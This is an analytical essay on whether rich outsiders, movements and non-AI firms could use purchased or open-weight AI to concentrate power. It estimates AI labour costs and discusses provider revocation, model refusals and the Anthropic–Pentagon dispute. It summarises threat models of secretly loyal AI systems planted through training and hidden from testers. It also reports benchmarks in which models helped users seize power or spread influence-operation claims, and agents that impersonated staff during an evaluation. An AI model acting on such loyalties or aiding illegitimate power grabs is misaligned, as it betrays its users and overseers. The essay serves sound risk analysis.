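# Wealthy individuals, movements and companies without frontier AI as possible concentrators of power

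## Who the outsiders are and what dominance would require

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain control over important decisions without effective checks. Most research on it concerns people who are already close to power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) judge that leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to seize a country with AI. Wealthy individuals, political and religious movements, and ordinary companies get less attention, although many of them have a lot of money, followers or data. Can someone who owns no leading model use AI to dominate a country?

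A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models as capable, or nearly as capable, as any that exist at the time. An insider is a person with authority inside a frontier developer, such as a chief executive or senior researcher. An outsider is a private person, movement or company that neither trains frontier models nor governs a state.

Outsiders can get AI in two main ways. They can buy access to a model that runs on the computers of the seller or a cloud company, and send it work through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The seller can cut off this access. Outsiders can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) are available to anyone, and run it on their own hardware. Nobody can recall the model once it has been downloaded.

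### What counts as dominance

Rich people and large firms have long shaped politics, so dominance has to mean more than that. A donor who persuades a minister has influence, but the minister still makes the decision and could refuse. Controlling an institution goes further than influence. The owner of a newspaper decides what it prints, although courts, competitors and voters still limit what the newspaper can do. Controlling a state means directing its armed forces, police, taxation and administration, with no body able to overrule or remove the person in charge.

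Even that falls short of the most extreme outcome. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution now makes all the important decisions, so a group that captured the most powerful government on earth might still be far from that outcome. Economic power is dispersed too. According to the profile, Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, at $680 billion a year, equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output of $110 trillion.

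Influence over a state and control of it can look alike from the outside. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report and wrote the profile, described to 80,000 Hours a United States in which elections continue and nobody takes power by force. Biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Formally, those oligarchs have only influence. Whether they also have control depends on whether a president, a court or an electorate could still overrule them in practice.

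### Why taking power has needed many people

Large undertakings need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to 80,000 Hours. Any of these people can slow the work, leak it or walk out. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, a case Davidson and colleagues cite, the American attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The minimum coalition for an attempt to take power is the smallest set of people whose cooperation the attempt needs.

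That set can look surprisingly small. Drawing on the political scientist Erica De Bruin, 80,000 Hours lists coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain such cases. Soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. If plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and nobody contradicts them, the announcement can come true even if most of the army preferred the old government. Some plotters gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed, and nobody dares to object.

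Keeping a country takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic regime. So the coalition included the soldiers who stayed in barracks and the officials, traders and workers who turned up for work the next morning, as well as the ten or the 150 who seized power.

AI could reduce these requirements. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that money is hard to convert into labour today because people have particular skills and refuse some tasks, organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond a certain size, and an economy cannot quickly produce more adults. Most of these limits do not apply to a capable AI system, because its owner can make more copies as long as there is computing power to run them. Dictators have always depended on supporters to administer the state and prevent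 uprisings, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI aligned with a dictator's commands could end that dependence.

An outsider cannot start by replacing officials and soldiers with AI, because outsiders do not control posts in the ministry or the army. For a billionaire or a movement, AI first replaces hired help such as analysts, programmers, lawyers and speechwriters. This may eliminate almost all of the outsider's own staff, including many potential whistleblowers. But the outsider would still need army officers to stay in barracks, and cannot replace them with AI because they work for the state.

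*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own and that the company at first withheld from general release. The post argues that once comparable models spread to competitors and eventually to open-weight releases, a small group inside or outside a developer could disrupt vital digital infrastructure at a decisive moment, faster and with less expertise than before. This is plausible as a claim about sabotage. But sabotage would help a coup mainly by confusing the people who might resist, and the plotters would still need people to obey them once the systems were working again.

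### Three risk factors and the positions they require

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They identify three ways such AI would raise the risk of a coup, and each favours people who already hold a certain position.

Singular loyalty means that an AI system openly obeys one person or small group above law and institutions. In one of the report's scenarios, officials under pressure from a rival power buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. None of this requires secrecy. Davidson told AXRP that a president could present each step as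 the normal operation of the chain of command, and that opponents could not respond by installing their own AI because the government controls the machines.

An outsider would therefore need formal authority over the institution that deploys the AI. A company founder has that authority over the company and could staff all of it with obedient AI systems, as far as the AI's supplier allowed. The company would then be very disciplined, but the founder would still have no command over a police force.

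Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. A secretly loyal system would pursue that person's or group's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody planned for, whereas a simple backdoor triggers a few pre-selected behaviours. In the report's central scenario, a chief executive has AI systems insert the loyalty, each generation of systems passes it to the next, and the company's products eventually run inside the government and the military.

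Here the plotter must influence the model's training and evade the people who check the result. Davidson thought the team that gives a model its final character was best placed to do this, ideally working with the team that tests it. He also stressed how vulnerable such a plot would be to discovery, since records of the training data might survive and a new testing method could reveal the loyalty years later if anyone had kept a copy of the model. At the time of the report, researchers had trained models to conceal simple aims, but the deception was basic and easy to find.

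Davidson and colleagues say the beneficiary might instead be a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary, and that a few infiltrators could accomplish a lot if a state supported them with hacking and research. An outsider without a state's support would need an insider's help to plant such a loyalty in a frontier model. A partial exception is a company that adapts an open-weight model for a government client, because it controls the last stage of training and might not need a frontier developer's cooperation.

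Exclusive access means being able to use capabilities that rivals and overseers lack. The report expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers that can compete. Within each developer, it expects access to narrow as AI replaces the researchers who now work with the strongest models and executives claim unrestricted use for themselves. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, people with internal access would have far more powerful AI than people who had to wait a few months for its release.

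A chief executive has this access by default. A head of state would have to demand it, probably on grounds of national security. Ordinary customers can buy only what is also sold to their rivals and to the journalists and prosecutors watching them. Davidson and colleagues accept that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check, so an outsider's advantage would have to come from something other than the model, such as more computing power, private data or a privileged contract. Outsiders who rely on open-weight models also face a capability lag, the time by which one actor's best available model trails the best in existence.

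Developers can, however, grant exclusive access to outsiders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* lists the bank JPMorgan Chase among the partners. The post's main concern is that one private company decided, by its own criteria, who could defend themselves. The bank's advantage was real but brief. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, and in June it announced one of the same class for general use ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5"), though with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

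These requirements explain the report's choice of most likely actors. Developers' leaders control training and get access to the strongest models first. Heads of state and military officials command the institutions in which a loyal AI could use force, and can pressure developers for access. An outsider starts with none of these advantages and has to buy, borrow or win them.

There is a little historical support for this. The private coups Davidson could recall on the AXRP podcast mostly involved rich American companies in very poor countries. In the best-known case, a fruit company arranged a military coup that suited its interests. The company had a motive and resources, but it relied on soldiers who were in a position to seize power. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to take power with its own products.

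The ranking covers only coups. Davidson and colleagues set aside other paths to power without judging their plausibility, including one they call "outgrowing the state", in which an AI company comes to own most of a country's resources and buys control legally.

### Routes that do not need a frontier model

80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration of power: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. The routes differ in how much the AI model would have to do.

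Power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, require the most. The profile's military versions involve command over armed AI systems, secret loyalties, or hacking on a scale that requires a strong lead in cyber offence. Its other version requires such a large advantage in AI labour that one actor can out-plan and out-persuade everybody else. An outsider using the same model as the defenders has no such lead. Taking over a smaller institution requires less. People already take over companies with money alone, and good AI could lower the cost even if it gives them no lead.

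Economic forces concentrate power through wealth. Around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. If AI does more of that work, income moves from workers to owners of capital, and an owner of land, mines or shares might gain without training a model. Governments that draw most of their revenue from an automated sector would also have less reason to care whether their citizens prosper. Other forms of economic concentration in the profile require frontier AI. For instance, to outgrow the rest of the world, a company or country would need something like a lasting monopoly on the best AI and would have to start with more than half of world output. Outsiders could share in the general shift towards capital, but the largest gains might well go to AI developers.

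Epistemic interference means eroding most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. Some of it could happen without anyone causing it, since events may move too fast to follow. Biased AI advisers are mainly a tool for developers, because the bias has to be introduced in the model or the product built on it. Anyone with money can run a persuasion campaign. The profile's hypothetical example is intensive, personalised lobbying of each member of Congress, with offers of money and AI help for re-election. Hadshar expects the rich to keep an advantage in persuasion even when everyone has decent tools, because they can pay for far more AI labour, though she also expects the best models to remain proprietary or state-owned. The evidence on how well such campaigns work is unsettled. 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference the least studied of the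 three routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

The routes also reinforce one another. Wealth buys political access, which makes a power grab easier. A captured institution brings its captor more wealth and more control over information, and a confused public is less likely to resist any of this. An outsider would probably start with money or persuasion and gain control of the state late, if at all.

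### Four kinds of outsider

Outsiders differ mainly in what they bring to an attempt at dominance. Wealthy individuals bring money they can commit quickly, without persuading a board or a membership. They can also become patrons, outsiders who supply insiders with money, computing power or political protection in return for influence. They usually lack an organisation whose members would act for them out of conviction.

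Ideological and religious movements have committed members who work for little pay, trust one another and may already hold posts in ministries, the military and the courts. AI could do the work of organisers and administrators, whom these movements are short of. A movement that wins office is no longer an outsider, and its leaders then belong in the same category as heads of state.

Companies outside AI, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers, have staff, customers, data and sometimes essential infrastructure. Shareholders and regulators constrain them, and any political project would need many of their managers to cooperate. Large technology companies can be insiders or outsiders. Google is a frontier developer through Google DeepMind, while a cloud company that only rents out computers to run other firms' models is an outsider, though it has unusual leverage over frontier developers.

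State contractors work inside government without holding office. Data-integration contractors matter most here. They connect an agency's separate databases and run analysis and AI models on the combined data. Such a firm may shape what officials see and how they act on it, though it lacks a general's authority and a developer's control over how AI models are trained. Armed contractors are the oldest version of the problem. Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries fought for Russia, sent them towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up.

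Elon Musk has moved between these categories. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI and gave it money while owning no AI developer himself, which made him a patron, though as co-chair of its board he also had some of an insider's authority. He left the board in 2018 and founded his own developer, xAI, in 2023. xAI has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, according to the International Business Times UK (November 2026), so he is now an insider.

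Musk's career also gives a rough idea of what it costs an outsider to become a frontier developer. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok-4, the most expensive model at that time. Any billionaire's fortune exceeds that sum, though chips, data centres and researchers cost a great deal more. What Musk obtained with money and fame before 2023 is evidence about outsiders, but his use of Grok since then is evidence about people who own a frontier developer.

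## How much AI labour money can buy

Most rich people will not train a frontier model of their own, as Musk has, but they can buy access to other companies' models. They pay by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, use these tokens to do something like labour. Here, an "AI worker" means one agent running day and night.

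### From a budget to a workforce

80,000 Hours puts the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion. Someone with a third of that could spend $10 billion a year, about 3 per cent of their fortune, but would probably have to sell or borrow against shares to raise the cash.

If an AI worker costs $5 an hour and runs for all 8,760 hours of the year, it costs $43,800 a year, and $10 billion pays for about 228,000 of them. The average American works around 1,800 hours a year, according to Davidson and colleagues. The 228,000 AI workers would therefore work as many hours as about 1.1 million employees, and each employee's worth of hours would cost $9,000.

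Model prices give a rough check on the $5. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 article by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. An agent writing 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed the article assumes users will accept, produces 126,000 tokens an hour, which would cost about $7.60 with Opus and $1.50 with Kimi.

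Another Epoch AI estimate implies higher prices. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If those chips ran today's best models without a break, they would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current API prices, it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Assuming both figures refer to the same models, customers would pay between $9 and $90 for an hour of agent time. The range is wide partly because the price of an hour depends on what the agent does. An agent that rereads a long file at every step costs far more than one that writes short replies.

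The table gives the number of AI workers that different budgets would support at three assumed prices.

| Annual budget | $1.50 an hour | $5 an hour | $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 3,800 | 1,100 | 110 |
| $1 billion | 76,000 | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| $10 billion | 761,000 | 228,000 | 23,000 |

The world will probably have enough chips for a purchase of this size. On Li and Bye's figures, 228,000 agents would use less than 1 per cent of the capacity that manufacturers could build by the end of 2027.

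### What the workers can finish

AI agents often fail at the work people give them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

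That is fast progress, but a buyer would still have to throw away or repair most of the output. If failed projects take as much agent time as successful ones, each acceptable project costs about 2.4 times what the hourly price suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capability.

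Somebody therefore has to direct the agents and sort good work from bad. If one person can supervise 50 agents, the 228,000 agents would need about 4,600 supervisors at any moment. Because agents run all week and people work about 40 hours, that would take around 19,000 employees. If each person could supervise 500 agents, it would take about 1,900. So a billionaire can shed employees, and the potential whistleblowers among them, only as fast as agents become reliable enough to leave unsupervised. A bigger budget does not help, since more agents need more supervisors.

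Reducing supervision would be risky for anyone who wanted to avoid attention. In October 2026, during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. If a political plotter's agent did this to a ministry, it could harm the plot more than an agent that failed its task.

Extra workers also add less and less. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, limits on how far researchers can divide up their work could slow AI progress even with millions of automated researchers. Political work probably has similar limits. The United States Congress has 535 members, so 228,000 AI workers would be more than 400 per member, and the last hundred for each member would probably contribute very little.

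### Why relative advantage matters more than the number

The size of an AI workforce follows from a simple division:

AI workers = annual budget ÷ (hourly price × 8,760)

If the price of AI labour halves, two customers paying that price can each run twice as many agents, and the ratio between them stays the same. A newspaper with $10 million a year to spend on AI could run about 228 agents, a thousandth of the billionaire's total, but these might be enough to uncover what he was doing by reading company accounts and court records. A large government could match his whole budget. Cheap AI may well help the smaller side more, because the first few hundred agents do the most useful work.

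The absolute number of AI copies a company could run is also very uncertain. For 2030, Davidson and colleagues take a projection of 10²³ operations per second for the largest AI company and divide it by estimates of the human brain's computation, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. It could also run fewer copies at higher speed. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, does 30 eight-hour days of thinking in one day. However, these uncertainties don't affect the ratio of AI labour between two organisations using equally efficient models, which depends only on how much computing power each has.

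A frontier developer gets more AI labour per dollar because it pays what its models cost to run, while customers pay the selling price. If a developer spent $100 billion a year on agents for its own use, at $2.50 an hour, it would run about 4.6 million of them. That is 20 times as many as the outsider with $10 billion, because the developer's budget is ten times as large and its hourly cost is half as high. There is some support for the lower hourly cost, since Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI sells its GPT models at a gross margin of 50 per cent, which means they cost about half of what customers pay.

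The $100 billion assumption is more favourable to the developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or close to $40 billion a year. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would pass $100 billion in 2027, but much of the computing power trains new models or serves customers. A developer that kept a fifth of $100 billion for its own agents would run about 913,000 of them, four times as many as the outsider. Internal use is growing quickly, though, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values the use by OpenAI's researchers at API prices. An outsider who spent $10 billion a year with Anthropic would cover about a quarter of its present computing bill.

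Developers also get each capability before their customers do. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. On average, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year, which is a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13) every six months. At that rate, a developer whose internal models are six months ahead of those on sale might get 3.6 times as much of the same work per dollar, which would raise the assumed 20-fold advantage to about 72-fold.

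A lead is worth more when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a performance level is first reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A six-month lead is therefore worth an 8.7-fold difference in price at first and a 2.2-fold difference later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower average fall of five- to tenfold a year, which makes six months worth a 2.2- to 3.2-fold difference. It also finds that the cost of running the newest models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. An outsider's costs will therefore rise if they always use the best model available, but fall if they accept last year's capability.

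Multiplying 20 by 3.6 probably counts some of the advantage twice. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices may drop fastest at first because companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition removes it. That premium is profit, which the assumed $2.50 already excludes. Nils Lehr, a commenter on their article, added that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the price drop. Another commenter expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of benchmark answers. This seems right for political work, which can't be checked against a list of correct answers.

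But the calculation covers only tasks that both sides' models can do. If the developer's internal model can do something that no model on sale can, the outsider cannot make up the difference by running more copies. Davidson and colleagues cite research in which human workers three standard deviations above the median were 25 times as productive as the median worker. If AI systems vary as much, a better model could be worth more than a much larger workforce of weaker ones.

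### What money alone cannot buy

Developers do not sell access to all of their AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours warns that access to the best capabilities could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or competition weakens. A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to chosen partners and finally to the public. It can also sell a version with safeguards to everyone and a less restricted one only to customers it approves.

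Anthropic has both delayed and restricted access to Claude Mythos. Project Glasswing partners had the first version for about two months before Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, on general sale in June 2026. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, but customers can't get it without Anthropic's approval, however long they wait.

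The early access is hard to value. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the first Mythos model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On the average price trend, a two-month lead is equivalent to a price difference of only about 1.5 times. This understates the advantage if the partners could find or test attacks beyond the ability of any model on sale. A billionaire might get around the restriction by buying a cybersecurity company that already had access, but the company would keep that access only as long as Anthropic approved of how it used the model.

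Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to them. Glasswing partly did this, but Anthropic chose the partners. A developer that chose its political allies as partners could use the same arrangement to concentrate power.

Priority is also hard to buy when computing power is scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand for tokens around tenfold. It expected frontier access to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Some rationing had already begun. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic telling subscribers that they would use up their session limits faster at peak hours. In November the analyst Nick Patience cited a survey in which 62 per cent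 of companies using Claude said rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini.

A very rich customer could try to avoid the queue with a long contract, but other buyers have already reserved much of the capacity. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, the company's large committed cloud capacity is mostly sold out through 2027 and partly sold out for 2028. Amazon does hold back some capacity for customers without such commitments, including users of Bedrock, its service for access to AI models.

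Some evidence suggests that the shortage is easing. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who think that some start-ups rented too many servers. Parekh (2026) reported in the industry newsletter *AI* on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30 per cent. Cheaper chips would help an outsider run open-weight models, but not Fable or GPT-6.2 Astra, which customers cannot install on rented servers. The developers of those two models would still decide whom to serve first.

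### When an ordinary customer could still get ahead

An outsider's main opponent may be a regulator, a rival company or an opposition party rather than a frontier developer, and many of these have barely started to use AI. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in August 2026, and only one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. By contrast, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI.

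A rich individual with a small private office can start using a new model on the day of its release. A public agency may first need a budget, a tender and a security review. If these take a year, the agency has no AI workers for that year, however large its budget. Even though the product is open to everybody, the individual would in effect have a year of exclusive access relative to the agency, much longer than the two months that the Glasswing partners had relative to the public.

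This head start is most useful where the buyer can act without anyone's consent, for example by buying land and shares or filing lawsuits and planning objections. A large force of agents could submit more documents than a court or planning office could read. The head start is less useful when the buyer needs a decision from a slow institution, because a court that takes two years to rule makes both sides wait. An overwhelmed office might also charge higher fees or refuse filings written by machines.

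80,000 Hours suggests that strong commercial competition could even out people's capabilities by giving consumers smarter and smarter models. That would limit how long an early buyer stayed ahead. A year may be long enough to complete a takeover or win an election, but holding on to a state takes longer. After that year, opponents could hire equally capable agents, perhaps for a thirteenth of what the buyer had paid, and the buyer would lose the advantage unless they had used it to gain something lasting, such as a company or a change in the law.

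## How AI developers can cut off a customer

An outsider who buys AI labour keeps it only as long as the provider agrees. The provider can end or narrow a customer's access, which is called revocation. This can take effect within minutes, and a billionaire with 228,000 AI workers could lose them all at once. But the provider must first find out who the customer is and what they are doing, and then decide that it objects.

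### Screening and contract terms

Providers learn something about a customer at sign-up. OpenAI asks organisations to submit a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. Anyone spending $10 billion a year would also have to deal with sales staff and lawyers, and could hardly stay anonymous. Smaller customers are harder to identify, because an employee or a newly formed consultancy can open the account. The provider then sees a genuine document and a valid means of payment, but not who is behind the project.

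Anthropic already refused to sell to companies in China, but some of them had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI developers had got around its restrictions, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

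Contract terms define misuse in advance and usually let the provider suspend service without going to court first. They give the provider no information about what the customer actually does. They also allow most political work. In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign and lobbying content to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A rich person who openly uses Claude to draft bills and lobby for them probably doesn't violate Anthropic's rules.

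### What the models refuse

Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, highlights a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks.

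Anthropic's reason is close to the idea of a minimum coalition. It wants Claude's refusals to replace those of the people whom a plotter with AI no longer needs. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life.

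In practice, models often help users who seek power. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 576 requests about gaining or reducing power to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce another party's power without any gain to the user, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take another party's power for the user. For this last type of request, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the victim was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, but models still gave at least some useful help in almost 59 per cent of the cases involving a whole society.

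Models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent to 35 per cent. The models that refused the most power-related requests also tended to refuse more of the unrelated control requests, which suggests that general caution, rather than a specific rule about power, explains much of the difference. Martorell and colleagues also described some users as newcomers and others as already dominant. Refusals rose slightly with the user's power when they pooled the three types of request, but they found no detectable effect within any single type. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help it take power roughly doubled.

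These figures are a rough guide to how much protection refusals give. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and each request was a single message that stated the goal but no method. A model might refuse more often if it could reason, or if the request described a plan involving fraud or violence. But a real plotter need not state the goal. The model has only the conversation and any attached files to go on, and it usually cannot check whether users are who they say they are.

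*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on political persuasion, using claims from more than 2,100 real influence operations by authoritarian states, and found that most would help spread the claims at least some of the time. Some models invented details that made a claim more harmful, while others toned it down. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models and found that the strictest were not the hardest to circumvent. A high refusal rate may therefore put off casual users without stopping determined ones.

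### Monitoring, investigation and suspension

A provider can catch some of the misuse that its model fails to refuse. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Investigators can then examine the accounts that automated systems flag, looking for shared payment details or similar prompts across accounts, which no single conversation would reveal.

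A provider can monitor only the work that passes through its systems. If an agent compiles a list of senior officials and their business interests, the provider cannot tell from the list whether a journalist or a blackmailer wanted it. Some large customers also negotiate agreements that stop the provider from storing their prompts, which leaves investigators little to examine.

Providers suspend accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks that broke its policies. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The operators had Claude decide when more than 100 fake social media accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. A political outsider might buy a similar service, though none of the posts went viral, and the case is better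 evidence about small operators than about rich ones.

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a much larger customer, a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content because of its privacy commitments. Its president, Brad Smith, credited the Guardian with information that the company could not have obtained itself. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, and the company acted only after people inside the customer's organisation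 had talked to journalists.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through contractors such as Palantir. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

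In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing laws did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of work with the government and the military's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

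Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on classified military systems (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he should not have rushed it.

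In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The definition in a 2018 act on federal purchasing covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

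Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then government lawyers had backed away from arguing that the company had a back door into its deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth made the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling also struck down the contractor ban and the president's order. But the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and by June it had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

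On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. He cited restrictions inside Claude that had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation that had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin had given that dispute little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

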